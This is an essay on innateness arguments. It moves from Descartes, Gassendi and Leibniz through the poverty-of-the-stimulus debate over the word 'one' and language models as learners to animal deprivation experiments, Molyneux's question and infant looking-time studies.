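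Descartes has concluded that God caused the idea, but he still has to establish how he received it, because God could have given it to him through his senses. He argues that it did not come from the senses, because it has never come to him unexpectedly, as sensory ideas do, and that he did not invent it, because he cannot add anything to it or take anything away. He concludes that it is innate, the only one of his three classes left, and compares it to the mark a craftsman leaves on his work.

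This second elimination is much weaker. People learn a great deal through their senses without being surprised, and children who hear about God every week from parents and priests might never notice acquiring the idea. The claim that he cannot alter the idea is a version of the splitting test, which does not rule out that someone constructed the idea.

Descartes considers whether he could have constructed the idea of the infinite by denying limits, much as he thinks of darkness by denying light. He replies that he could not recognise his own doubts and wants as defects unless he already had the idea of something more perfect to compare himself with. He also considers whether he might have all God's perfections in himself as undeveloped potential, given that his knowledge keeps growing. He answers that having to grow is an imperfection, that his knowledge will never actually become infinite,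 and that a mere potential cannot cause anything. In *The Third Meditation*, Nolan connects these replies to how the meditator forms new ideas, by drawing on others he already has. No other idea represents an actually infinite being, so he has nothing to form this one from.

### Enlarging human perfections

Gassendi thought Descartes could have built his idea of God from experience. He argued, in Cottingham's translation, that the mind can enlarge and diminish the ideas it receives. We know people who live for a long time and have some power, knowledge and goodness. We enlarge these qualities as far as we can and call the result eternal, omnipotent, omniscient and supremely good. Gassendi argued that such an idea has no more objective reality than the finite ideas that went into it. He added that nobody has an idea of the infinite. Someone who uses the word labels something he does not grasp,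 and an idea of God based on human beings is no better than an idea of an elephant based on a tick. Gassendi also suggested that Descartes had simply heard other people describe God.

Descartes answered this last point by asking where the first people to speak of God got the idea. If they came up with it themselves, we could too, and if God revealed it to them, then God exists. But this argument overlooks the possibility that many generations built up the idea, each imagining slightly greater gods than the last.

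Descartes answers the point about enlargement by saying that the enlarged perfections are greater than the ones we started from, so something has to explain the increase. He argues that we could not conceive of anything greater than all created things unless we already had the idea of God. He denies that we must grasp the infinite completely to have an idea of it, since we do not grasp anything completely. He also disagrees with Gassendi that "infinite" is the negative notion. He thinks "finite" is, because to call a thing finite is to deny that it is infinite.

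The counting list suggests that people can enlarge an idea without having a model to aim at. A child who understands that every number is followed by a larger one has learned a short rule. If she then thinks that the rule never stops applying, she has an idea of something without end, which she has made from "one more" and "not". Descartes could reply that this is the wrong sort of endlessness. He told Caterus that he calls the series of numbers *indefinite*, because we fail to find a limit to it, and keeps *infinite* for God, in whom we positively understand that there is no limit. So the dispute depends on whether anybody has this positive understanding. Descartes found it when he examined his own mind and Gassendi did not, and neither man offered a way to check. But Gassendi's account seems to explain everything people say about God's power and knowledge.

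Gassendi also attacked the causal principle. He said that a house gets all its reality from the builder, but the builder does not have that reality in himself. He only takes materials from elsewhere and assembles them. Descartes replied that the form of the house, as distinct from its materials, must come from the builder. He had made nearly the same point in defence of invented ideas, arguing that if using borrowed parts meant that we invent nothing, the sculptor Praxiteles never made a statue, because he did not produce the marble. This works for statues, but it concedes that a mind can give an idea form that was not in the materials. Descartes then has to show that the mind can never add enough, and his only support is the three levels of reality, which an unpersuaded reader has little reason to accept.

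### What instances cannot show

In the *New Essays*, Leibniz argues, without appealing to levels of reality, that the senses give us only instances, and that no number of instances shows that something *must* be so. The Greeks and the Romans saw day turn into night within every twenty-four hours and could easily have taken this for a universal rule, but it fails on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, where the sun stays below the horizon for weeks in winter. Yet we know that two and three must make five everywhere. Leibniz concludes that the proof of such truths depends on principles the mind has in itself.

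He is right about instances, as a rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace makes clear. Suppose something has happened on every one of $n$ occasions, and we began with no idea how likely it was. The probability that it will happen next time is then

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

After ten thousand sunrises, the probability of another is about 0.9999. It approaches 1 with each sunrise but never reaches it. Even someone who was certain that the sun would always rise would not know from that alone that it must.

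The knowledge that two and three must make five need not be innate. A child can acquire the ideas of two, three and five by handling pebbles, and then see by comparing them that two and three make five. Locke and Hume both thought that mathematical knowledge works roughly this way, with experience supplying the ideas and reasoning supplying the necessity. Leibniz replied to the old maxim that there is nothing in the intellect that was not first in the senses by adding "except the intellect itself". That is fair, but it leaves only the ability to compare ideas and notice a contradiction as innate, and Locke never denied that people are born able to reason. Leibniz's argument shows that a learner could not acquire this knowledge just by collecting instances, but it does not exclude acquiring it by also thinking about them.

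He also assumes that we can recognise necessity. Geometers long thought that the angles of a triangle must add up to 180 degrees, but this holds only on a flat surface. Sometimes we may need to explain only why people *feel* that something has to be so, and Hume explained that feeling by habit alone.

### What infants know about "one"

In the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, Chomsky and his followers infer that something innate must guide children's choice of rules when they learn a language. Children hear a limited number of sentences, and many different rules fit those sentences, yet children who grow up together arrive at the same rules.

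One much-discussed example is the word "one" in the sentence "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one". Adults take "one" to mean "red ball". Linguists explain this by saying that "red ball" is a unit within the phrase "this red ball", and that "one" stands for units of that kind. A child might suppose instead that the phrase has no such internal unit, or that "one" stands for the bare noun, "ball". The argument then goes like this:

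1. In adult English, "one" stands for a phrase such as "red ball" and not for a bare noun.
2. Sentences that would correct a child who supposed otherwise hardly ever occur.
3. Sentences that fit both suppositions cannot help the child to choose.
4. Children nevertheless understand "one" correctly from the time they begin to combine words.
5. So the wrong supposition never occurs to them, and something innate excludes it.

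The sentences in the second premise are rare because every red ball is also a ball. Whenever an adult uses "one" for a red ball, a child who takes it to mean "ball" finds nothing wrong. To discover her mistake, she would need to hear something like "Chris has a red ball but Max doesn't have one" when she can see that Max has a blue ball.

Philosophers and linguists had mostly argued about such cases without collecting data. Lidz, Waxman and Freedman (2003), in *What infants know about syntax but couldn't have learned*, used data to check the premises about evidence and about children. They searched about 54,800 recorded utterances that adults made to two American children, Adam and Nina. The word "one" occurred in 1,129 of them, and in 792 it referred back to something. In 750 of those 792, the earlier phrase had too little structure to be informative, as when "one" refers back to "the bottle".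 Four uses were ungrammatical. Only two clearly showed that "one" stood for a phrase. That is about 0.25 percent of the 792 (the paper gives 0.2), which Lidz and colleagues call indistinguishable from noise.

A low percentage can still amount to a fair number of examples. The 164 hours of recorded conversation contain two decisive uses, or one every 82 hours. A child who hears five hours of conversation a day would hear about 22 a year, so the evidence is scarce but not absent. Lidz and colleagues do have a point about noise, since she would also hear about 45 ungrammatical uses.

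They then tested 24 infants of about 18 months, two of whom did not watch to the end. Each infant sat in front of a large screen, with a parent behind who wore a visor and could not see the screen. A picture of, for example, a yellow bottle appeared three times, and a recorded voice said "Look! A yellow bottle." Then two bottles, one yellow and one blue, appeared side by side for eight seconds. Half the infants heard "Now look. What do you see now?" The others heard "Now look. Do you see another one?"

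Infants tend to look at something new unless what they hear directs them elsewhere. Those who heard the neutral question looked longer at the blue bottle. If the infants who heard "one" had taken it to mean "bottle", both pictures would have matched, and they should have preferred the blue bottle too. Instead, they looked longer at the yellow bottle, as though they had heard "another yellow bottle".

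Perhaps "another" made the infants look for whatever was most like the last thing they had seen. To check this, Lidz and colleagues asked 11 more infants about "another bottle" and 11 others about "another yellow bottle". Only the infants who heard "yellow" clearly preferred the yellow bottle. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the lack of a clear preference among 11 infants is not strong evidence that they had none.

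The experiment makes it likely that infants of this age expect "another one" to be yellow, but it is less clear whether they expect this because of syntax. An infant might understand "one" as "a thing of the kind we were just talking about", without assuming anything about which words form a unit. The psychologist Michael Tomasello raised this possibility in a 2004 reply, *Syntax or Semantics?*

John Payne, Geoffrey Pullum, Barbara Scholz and Eva Berlage later challenged the premise about adult English too. They searched large collections of text for uses of "one", and reported in *Anaphoric* One *and Its Implications* (2013) that it does sometimes stand for a noun on its own. If they are right, infants do not know the rule attributed to them, because English has no such rule.

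### Learning from what never happens

Regier and Gahl (2004), in *Learning the unlearnable*, accepted the corpus count and the experiment but disputed the third premise, that sentences which fit both suppositions cannot help the child choose between them. If "one" just meant "ball", adults who had mentioned a red ball would sometimes use "one" for a blue or green ball, but they never do. A child who notices that this use is missing has evidence against "ball", even though every sentence she has heard is consistent with that meaning.

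Regier and Gahl make this exact with a rule called the size principle. Let $|H|$ be the number of different kinds of example that a hypothesis $H$ allows. If the examples are a random selection from these, the probability of any particular one is $1/|H|$, and the probability of a series of $n$ examples is $1/|H|^n$. When a narrow hypothesis covers a subset of what a broad one allows, and all $n$ examples fall inside that subset, the evidence favours the narrow hypothesis by

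$$\frac{P(\text{examples}\mid \text{narrow})}{P(\text{examples}\mid \text{broad})}=\left(\frac{|H_{\text{broad}}|}{|H_{\text{narrow}}|}\right)^{n}$$

If there are only red balls and blue balls, "red ball" allows half as many kinds of ball as "ball" does. After one example, the evidence favours "red ball" by 2 to 1, and after five by $2^5$, or 32 to 1. Regier and Gahl gave their learner four hypotheses, the right one and three versions of "ball", and treated all four as equally likely at the start. Five examples raise the probability of the right one from 25 percent to 32/35, about 91 percent. With five colours of ball instead of two, that probability would be 99.9 percent.

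The recordings of Adam and Nina contained 31 uses of "one" that referred back to a phrase like "this red ball", an average of one use every 5.3 hours. At that rate, a child would hear five in about 26 hours of conversation, which takes a few days.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the examples are a random selection. If all the balls in the house are red, "ball" and "red ball" predict the same examples, and the child learns nothing however many she hears. If all five examples come from a single game with the same ball, they provide little more evidence than one would, and the ratio is nearer 2 than 32. The learner also has a perfect memory. Regier and Gahl acknowledge that they left out sentences in which "one" stands for less than the whole phrase, as it does in "this red ball and that blue one". A learner who assumed that "one" always includes the adjective could not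 interpret that sentence.

In *When Domain-General Learning Fails and When It Succeeds* (2009), Lisa Pearl and Lidz identify a more damaging problem. Most of the time, "one" refers back to something like "a bottle", which has no adjective to keep or drop. Such uses fit both the hypothesis that "one" stands for bare nouns and the hypothesis that it stands for phrases, with or without an adjective. The bare-noun hypothesis is narrower, so by the size principle every such use counts in its favour, even though it is wrong. Because these uses greatly outnumber the helpful ones, a learner who attends to all the evidence reaches the wrong answer. A learner who ignores them does well, but Pearl and Lidz argue that only a rule specific to language would make a child do so.

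Regier and Gahl accept that every learner needs some constraints, and say we should ask whether the constraints on learning syntax are themselves syntactic. Their own learner starts with "red ball" as a possible unit, so the structures it considers are built in. They refute the general claim that evidence consistent with two hypotheses cannot favour either. Without that claim, nobody can infer innateness merely by counting decisive sentences. The nativist must also show that the indirect evidence would be insufficient, which requires saying what kind of learner the child is.

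### Language models as learners

Language models are a way to test what a particular kind of learner can do. Their designers do not build in nouns, phrases or any rule of grammar, so a model learns whatever grammar it has by predicting the next word. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) already credited such models with overturning claims that nobody could learn hierarchical structure from the statistics of sentences alone.

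Chomsky's best-known example involves that kind of structure. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child who had heard only short questions, such as "Is the dog hungry?", could equally conclude that the first "is" moves, and would then say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe two experiments on this choice. In 2018, Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both rules, and the networks learned the wrong one. When Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same examples with a more realistic training objective in 2025, their models learned the right rule. Neither team built in a rule of grammar or included sentences that would distinguish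 the two rules. The inductive bias from the training objective was enough to change which rule the models learned.

Futrell and Mahowald replied to 25 commentaries on their 2025 article, *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. They do not deny that children have innate biases, but argue that the biases a learner needs for language may be preferences rather than absolute prohibitions, and may be useful for much else besides language. One such bias, which they find in neural networks, is a preference for patterns in which words that help to predict each other are close together. Real languages tend to have such patterns, so a learner with this preference has an advantage before it hears anything. They therefore accept that the acquisition base must be rich, but doubt that it has to contain grammar.

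Some commentators think the models' success provides little evidence about people. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell point out in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that models can also learn artificial languages that break the patterns of human ones, and conclude that models lack children's innate biases. Other critics object that a model learns only which strings of words are common. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a learner trained on strings need not represent only strings, just as people learn a language from sounds but represent more than sounds.

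It is also hard to say what a model has to do to count as knowing a rule. According to Gary Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), models trained only to predict text seem unable to report whether a sentence is grammatical, although the probabilities they assign to sentences reflect grammaticality. Infants of 18 months cannot report this either, so Lidz, Waxman and Freedman inferred what the infants knew from where they looked.

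The most serious difficulty is the amount of text that models are trained on. Children hear roughly two to seven million words a year, so an 18-month-old has heard perhaps ten million at most, and a 12-year-old fewer than a hundred million. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than a hundred thousand times as much as the 12-year-old has heard. What a learner can get from that much text is almost no evidence of what it could get from the amount a child hears. At the rate of two decisive uses of "one" in 54,800 utterances, a collection of that size would contain many millions of them.

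A yearly competition called the BabyLM Challenge limits entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in its stricter version. In the first round, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues reported on in 2023, the winning models did better on the competition's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. This showed that a good deal of English grammar is learnable from roughly the number of words a child hears. In the second round, in 2024, entries generally did better the more computing they used in training. This complicates the comparison with children, because much of that computing goes into repeated passes over the same text, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

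Nobody has yet settled how far this approach can go. In their 2026 reply, Futrell and Mahowald still leave open whether some structures are beyond any model trained on a human amount of data. They note that training a small model can cost as little as 36 cents in electricity, so researchers can afford to train many and vary the training data. Most of this work has been on English, but children learn every language at about the same pace.

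Even a model that learned all of English from ten million words would only show that the words are enough for *some* learner without built-in grammar. That would refute the claim that no such learner is possible, but it would not show that children are such learners. Philip Resnik, another commentator, compares sharks and dolphins, which both find prey they cannot see. Sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes, so a complete account of how sharks do it would not explain how dolphins do. Children also have things that a model trained on text lacks, such as the sight of a ball and a parent pointing at it. These may let them manage with fewer words or learn by a different method.

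To connect the two, we would need a model that learns the same rules as a child in a similar way, making similar mistakes in a similar order. Two of the commentaries, one by Katherine Howitt and Lidz, argue that current models do not learn this way. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models and children learn differently, but reply that understanding how models learn still helps to explain how language learning is possible at all.

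Another reason for caution is that people wrote the text that language models learn from. If people have an innate preference for certain grammatical structures, those structures will appear throughout their writing, and a model with no such preference could learn them from it. The child's grammar would then be partly innate and the model's entirely learned, even though the two had the same content. Descartes raised a version of this point when he asked Gassendi where the first people to speak of God had got the idea.

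## Testing newborns and withholding experience

An argument from insufficient experience depends on an estimate of what the learner experienced and on assumptions about what a learner could do with that experience. Two other tests depend less on such estimates and assumptions. A researcher can look for a representation before the learner has had the relevant experience, for instance in a newborn. In a deprivation study, the researcher instead withholds the experience and sees whether the representation develops anyway. If the representation is present without the experience, the experience did not supply it. This inference is sound, but researchers can easily be wrong about which experiences the learner lacked.

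### Lorenz, Lehrman and the isolated animal

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, the study of animal behaviour as a product of evolution. They relied heavily on what Lorenz called the deprivation experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a songbird raised from the egg without hearing its own species. If the bird sang the usual song of its species the following spring, the early ethologists would have called the song innate.

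Lorenz thought of the experiment as withholding information. Senchuk (1986), in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, discusses Lorenz's example of the stickleback, a small fish whose males have red bellies and fight one another. If a male who has never seen a red belly attacks a dummy painted red underneath, as any other male would, Lorenz concludes that he has innate information about his rivals. But Lorenz noticed that the test is itself an experience. The fish might start with information only about "red" and learn immediately from the first dummy that the red belongs below. To check this, an experimenter could paint some dummies red on the back and others red on the belly, show each fish only one, and compare their first responses.

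The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published the best-known objection in *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior* (1953). An experimenter can withhold particular experiences, but not all experience. The isolated songbird has still heard its own voice, moved its muscles, eaten and kept warm. Its song shows that it did not need to hear other birds, but it may have needed some of these other experiences.

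Lehrman's examples included the pecking of newly hatched chicks, which have had no practice outside the egg. Zing-Yang Kuo, the critic of instincts, had watched chick embryos through windows he made in the shell. He reported that the heartbeat makes the embryo's head nod from about the third day, and that nodding, opening the bill and swallowing become linked well before hatching. Kuo thought that pecking develops out of these movements. He may have been wrong, but raising a chick in isolation after it hatches could not show that.

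Tinbergen came to agree, and by 1963 he thought that the conclusion of a deprivation experiment "can only be formulated correctly in negative terms", by naming the part of the environment that turned out not to matter. This is close to O'Neill's proposal that a trait is innate only with respect to a named variation. Dhein, in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, argues that Lehrman's objection applies only to questions about how behaviour develops. A biologist who studies how an adult toad's nerves control its tongue can call the movement instinctive without losing anything. That seems right, but the origin of a representation is a question about development, so the objection applies fully to it.

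Lorenz replied in 1965 that no trait is innate as a whole, but that some of the information behind a trait can be innate. A callus forms on a person's palm where the skin has rubbed. Ostriches, however, hatch with calluses already where their legs will press on the ground. The pressure comes too late to explain this match, so Lorenz attributed it to natural selection among the ostrich's ancestors. Lorenz's answer works well for questions about content. A songbird needs food and warmth to sing at all, but they do not explain why it sings its species' song without ever having heard it.

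The experiment is much less informative when the animal fails. Lorenz warned that the experimenter may have withheld "building stones" needed for normal growth, or may have left out of the test whatever normally sets off the behaviour. For example, Bernard Riess raised rats in cages with nothing they could pick up, then put the pregnant females in a test cage with strips of paper. They did not build proper nests, which Lehrman took as evidence that rats need earlier practice in carrying things. Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, a student of Lorenz, suspected that the unfamiliar cage had disturbed them. When he gave inexperienced rats nesting material in their home cages, some of them built nests straight away.

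### What ducklings hear in the egg

Gilbert Gottlieb found a case in which the experience that mattered came from the animal itself. A mallard calls her ducklings out of the nest after they hatch, and they strongly prefer her call to those of other species. The review *Developmental and dynamic systems* describes how ducklings have this preference even if they hatch from eggs kept in isolation, so by Lorenz's original test it would be innate. But mallard embryos begin to make sounds before they hatch. When Gottlieb silenced them, the ducklings did not prefer the mallard call. When he also played a chicken's call to silenced embryos in isolation, they hatched preferring the chicken's call.

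Ordinary isolation missed this because withholding sounds from hatching onward starts too late. Reynolds (1977), in *Embryonic auditory experience and maternal call recognition*, reports that embryos of the Peking duck, a domestic form of the mallard, begin to hear themselves and their siblings late on the 24th day. On the day before hatching, they already respond selectively to the maternal call.

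Silencing an embryo could also have harmed it in some general way. The best check is to restore only the missing experience. Gottlieb (1982), in *Development of species identification in ducklings*, found that mallard embryos must hear the call that embryos make when content, at four notes per second, to develop the normal preference for the mother's call. General harm would not explain why the rate matters. The result also shows that the useful experience need not be the one an experimenter would think of first, since the preference for a mother's call depends on hearing an embryo's call.

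Other effects are even less obvious. According to the introduction to *Exposure to calls before hatching affects the post-hatching behaviour of domestic chickens*, sounds that reach a bird in the egg can affect its wariness of new food and how it later responds to kinds of call it never heard in the egg. Researchers who look only for experiences that resemble the finished ability would miss these influences.

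The duckling's starting endowment may still matter. *When sounds come alive* describes an experiment in which researchers transplanted part of the neural tube, the tissue that develops into the brain and spinal cord, from quail embryos into chicken embryos. The chicks came to prefer quail calls. In *Listen to the birdie*, a news report on this work by Kevin Long and colleagues, Weitzman describes the preference as inborn. Gottlieb's experiments raise the question of whether the quail tissue also changed the sounds the embryos made. If so, the transplant could have worked partly by changing what the chicks heard before hatching.

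Human newborns, too, have heard a lot before birth. Anthony DeCasper and Melanie Spence (1986) asked pregnant women to read a passage aloud twice a day in the last six weeks of pregnancy. Soon after birth, their babies could choose what they heard by changing the rhythm of their sucking on a dummy. They chose the familiar passage over a new one, even when a stranger read it. A newborn's preference for a sound is therefore weak evidence of anything innate, but a preference for something visible is better evidence because there is very little to see in the womb.

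### Late development and damage

Testing newborns can also miss innate capacities that develop later. To separate growth from practice, Leonard Carmichael raised salamander embryos in the 1920s in water containing an anaesthetic, so they grew but could not move or respond to anything. After untreated embryos had begun to swim, he moved the drugged ones to clean water. Kohn (2024) recounts that they went on to swim like the others. An ability that appears only after days of normal life may therefore not depend on practice during those days. Researchers cannot do this experiment with children, so when a child first understands something at three, growth or three years of experience could explain it.

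Deprivation can also destroy what was already there. In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many cells in the visual cortex of very young kittens responded to both eyes before the kittens had seen any patterns. When the researchers kept one eye closed for the first two or three months, hardly any cells responded to that eye afterwards. The connections had formed without visual experience but needed it to last, so somebody who tested only the older kittens might wrongly conclude that experience was needed to form them.

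Deprivation studies should therefore test animals at the beginning as well as the end. If an ability was present at first but is gone by the end, it must have been lost. If it is absent both times, it may never have formed.

### The retina's own signals

Some of the order that Hubel and Wiesel found in inexperienced kittens comes from activity that the eyes produce before they can see. Markus Meister, Rachel Wong and colleagues (1991) laid retinas from fetal cats and newborn ferrets on a grid of electrodes. They recorded bursts of activity that spread from cell to cell, forming a wave that crossed part of the retina every minute or two. These spontaneous bursts refine the layers for the left and right eyes, and they are the ones in Ritchie's example of an unlearned process that follows a learning rule.

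The waves can teach the brain where cells are. A simple version of the rule is

$$\Delta w_i=\eta\,y\,x_i$$

where $w_i$ is the strength of the connection from retinal cell $i$ to some cell in the brain, $x_i$ and $y$ are the activity of the two cells, and $\eta$ sets how fast the connection changes. Connections grow when both cells are active together. Suppose every retinal cell is active 5 percent of the time. Two cells that fire independently are active together 0.25 percent of the time, while two neighbours that always take part in the same waves are active together 5 percent of the time, which is twenty times as often. If connections also compete for a limited total strength, each brain cell will end up with inputs from one small patch of one retina.

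The waves may also carry information about how the world will look. Xinxin Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal Waves Prime Visual Motion Detection by Simulating Future Optic Flow*, studied mice before their eyes opened. For a short period, the waves tended to travel in the direction in which images cross the retina when a mouse moves forward. When the team disrupted this pattern over several days, cells in a visual area of the midbrain developed abnormal responses to motion. The mice had something like practice in seeing motion before they had ever seen anything move.

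It is hard to say whether the result of such practice is innate or acquired. Gottlieb argues in *Probabilistic epigenesis* (2007) that spontaneous and sensory activity both help to shape the nervous system, and that development cannot be divided into a part due to genes and a part due to the environment. Lorenz would have called the result innate. He joked that an embryo might have an "innate schoolmarm", an evolved mechanism that teaches it before it hatches.

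Senchuk replies to Lorenz by imagining a chick whose eggshell develops red spots on the inside only if the outside temperature is within certain limits. By pecking at the spots, the embryo learns to peck at small red things, which will later include seeds. The same temperatures may determine whether there will be any red seeds. In a deprivation experiment that began at hatching, the pecking would appear innate, although the chick had learned it partly from the state of the outside world.

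We can decide such cases by asking what explains the match between the representation and the world, as Lorenz did with the ostrich. In Senchuk's example, a different climate would have produced a different chick, so some of the match is acquired. The direction of the mouse's waves matches a kind of motion the mouse has not yet seen, and evolution is the likely explanation. The content is therefore innate, even though the brain takes it in by a process that works like learning. Part of that process may still depend on the outside world. Alexandre Tiriac and colleagues (2018) found that light passing through the closed eyelids of newborn mice affects the waves, so an experimenter still has to specify which features of the waves would be the same in the dark.

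### Monkeys reared without faces

Two experiments on monkeys seem to support opposite conclusions about whether a representation of faces is innate. In *Face Perception in Monkeys Reared with No Exposure to Faces* (2008), Yoichi Sugita separated ten Japanese macaques from their mothers within hours of birth. The monkeys saw no faces for six months, a year or two years, because their caretakers wore masks, but they had toys and flowers to look at.

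Sugita then showed the monkeys pairs of photographs and recorded where they looked. They preferred both human and monkey faces to other objects. He also let them grow used to one face and then showed it beside a new one. They looked longer at the new face, whether human or monkey, so they could tell individuals of either species apart. Each monkey then spent a month seeing only human faces or only monkey faces. It was soon good at distinguishing only faces of the species it had seen, and had great difficulty regaining the ability with the other species. The monkeys therefore seemed to start with a broad ability that experience narrowed.

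Michael Arcaro, Peter Schade and colleagues (2017) reached a different result in *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation*. They raised three rhesus macaques without letting them see faces, having staff wear welding masks, and compared their brain scans with those of monkeys raised normally. A normal macaque has several patches in the lower part of its visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. The three deprived monkeys did not develop these patches, but they did have patches that responded to hands and a normal map of the visual field, so they did not have a general visual defect. In pictures, the normal monkeys kept looking at faces, while the deprived monkeys looked more at hands.

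The brain scans do not contradict Sugita's findings, because the scans show whether the brain has a region devoted to faces, while Sugita tested what the monkeys could do. A monkey can tell two faces apart without such a region, just as a person can tell two unfamiliar keys apart without a region devoted to keys. A scan also averages activity over many thousands of cells, so it can miss a few scattered cells that respond to faces.

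The findings about looking are harder to reconcile because one set of monkeys preferred faces and the other did not, but the tests also differed. Sugita put a face next to an object, and the monkeys may have preferred the face because its pattern of contrasts was striking or because it was new. Arcaro and his colleagues used pictures containing both faces and hands, and these monkeys had received food and toys from hands since birth. A weak preference for faces could easily appear in a choice between a face and an object and disappear when hands were also present. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from ten monkeys of one species and three of another.

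Studies of newborn humans suggest what the weak preference might be. Carolyn Goren, Merrill Sarty and Paul Wu (1975) moved paddles slowly in front of 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a schematic face than to follow the same features jumbled. Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Francesca Simion (2004) found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even if the patterns look nothing like faces. If the preference is no more than this, only something like "more at the top" is innate. That would be enough to make babies look at faces, and they could then learn what faces are by looking at them.

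Arcaro and his colleagues propose a similar process for the patches, in which monkeys look at whatever matters to them, and what they look at shapes the part of the cortex that handles the centre of the field of view. But N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues (2020) found that when people blind from birth feel 3D-printed models, their brains respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, in much the same place as in sighted people. These people had never seen a face, but they had touched faces, including their own. The monkeys in both experiments could presumably feel their own faces too, so even without seeing faces they still had some experience of them.

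### Molyneux's question

The question of whether sight and touch share a representation is much older. In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux asked Locke whether a man blind from birth, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which by looking if he gained his sight. Locke printed the question in the second edition of the *Essay* and agreed with Molyneux that the man could not, because he would not yet have learned how things that feel a certain way look. Leibniz thought the man could, if somebody told him that the two things in front of him were the cube and the sphere. He could then reason that a cube has corners and a sphere has none, whether he sees or touches them.

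*The Newly Sighted Fail to Match Seen with Felt* (Richard Held, Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been blind from birth, four because of cataracts and one because of a clouded cornea. Within two days of surgery on the first eye, each patient examined a block made of simple shapes and then had to pick it out from a pair. They were right 98 percent of the time when they felt both the first block and the pair, and 92 percent of the time when they saw both. When they felt the first block and then looked at the pair, they were right only 58 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

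The high score for sight alone was meant to show that the patients could see well enough. John Schwenkler objected in 2012 that it does not show they could see shape. A person can match two pictures by their outlines and patches of light without seeing either as a solid object, and felt shapes have no outlines or patches of light to match. He suggested letting patients walk around the objects or watch them move. If the patients still failed, the result would be much better evidence for Locke.

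Some of the patients returned for another test, and they had improved greatly at matching what they felt to what they saw, in one case within about five days and without any training. They may have learned the connection between the senses very quickly, or they may always have had it and needed a few days to start seeing solid shapes. The lack of sight may also have damaged their visual system, as it did in Hubel and Wiesel's kittens. Because the patients had gone at least eight years without useful sight, a failure is weak evidence about what they could have done as newborns.

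Chicks can spend their first day in darkness without harm, which avoids the problem of long deprivation. In *First-Sight Recognition of Touched Objects Shows That Chicks Can Solve Molyneux's Problem* (2024), Elisabetta Versace, Laura Freeland and Michael Emmerson hatched chicks in the dark and kept them there for 24 hours with either smooth or bumpy objects. When the chicks first saw light, they saw a smooth object and a bumpy one. Chicks raised with smooth objects approached the smooth one significantly more than chicks raised with bumpy objects did.

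The two groups differed only in what they had touched, so their behaviour must have depended on a connection between touch and sight that they did not learn by using both together. This is a clear success, and successes are the informative results in deprivation studies. However, the chicks had to distinguish surfaces, whereas Molyneux asked about a cube and a sphere. Chicks also walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so they may start with connections that human babies develop later. The result refutes the claim that no animal could match sight to touch without practice, but it leaves the question about people open.

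### What babies look at

A chick can walk to the object it prefers, but a newborn baby can do little except suck, turn its head and look. Most evidence about what babies know therefore comes from how long they look at things. In the simplest method, the experimenter shows two pictures and records which one the baby looks at longer. In *habituation*, the baby sees one kind of thing repeatedly until it loses interest, and the experimenter checks whether its interest returns when something changes. In a third method, the baby sees an event with a possible or an impossible outcome.

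Karen Wynn used the last method in *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992). In her first experiment, she tested 32 babies about five months old. Some saw a doll on a small stage, then a screen rose to hide it and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, there were either two dolls or only one. These babies looked longer when there was only one, and Wynn took this to mean they had expected two.

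Looking times are hard to interpret because babies look longer for several reasons. They often prefer something new, but they may prefer something familiar if they have not had enough time with it. In Wynn's experiment, a baby who liked seeing one doll again, as at the start, would behave like a baby who could add. Wynn partly answered this by showing that babies who saw one doll leave a pair looked longer when two remained, but a preference for the familiar also predicts that result, because those babies had seen two dolls at the start. An experimenter who would count longer looking at either outcome as success also has two chances of finding an effect in random data.

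Véronique Izard, Coralie Sann and colleagues (2009) used a better design for studying origins in their paper *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*. Their babies were 49 hours old on average, and the youngest was seven hours old. Each baby listened for two minutes to sequences that all had four syllables or all had twelve, then saw pictures of four objects and of twelve objects. The babies looked longer at the picture whose number matched what they were hearing. The same happened with six and eighteen, but they showed no clear preference with four and eight, so they seem to need a ratio of about three to one.

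Experience before birth is a much weaker explanation here than for voices. A fetus may hear sounds in groups, but it has not seen groups of objects, and the babies had to connect the two. They had seen some objects in their two days of life, but had hardly had time to learn that four syllables go with four things. The result is fairly good evidence that some rough sense of quantity, common to hearing and sight, is part of the acquisition base. It is not evidence of an innate idea of exactly four, which on Carey's account takes children years to construct. Each experiment had only 16 babies, and much of the related work since has come from overlapping groups of researchers.

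### Helpers and hinderers

A well-known finding about babies' moral preferences shows why small samples matter. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and failed. A second shape then helped by pushing it up, or a third pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either the second or the third shape, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. Many people took this as evidence that moral judgment has an innate basis, because babies that young can hardly have learned it from what adults tell them.

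Later experiments were less consistent. In 2018 Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined the published and unpublished results on babies' preference for helpful characters, and estimated that about two babies in three chose the helpful one. If that is the true rate, the chance that 12 babies in a row would choose the helpful character is $(2/3)^{12}$, or less than 1 percent. The original result was therefore due either to luck or to something about that laboratory's method.

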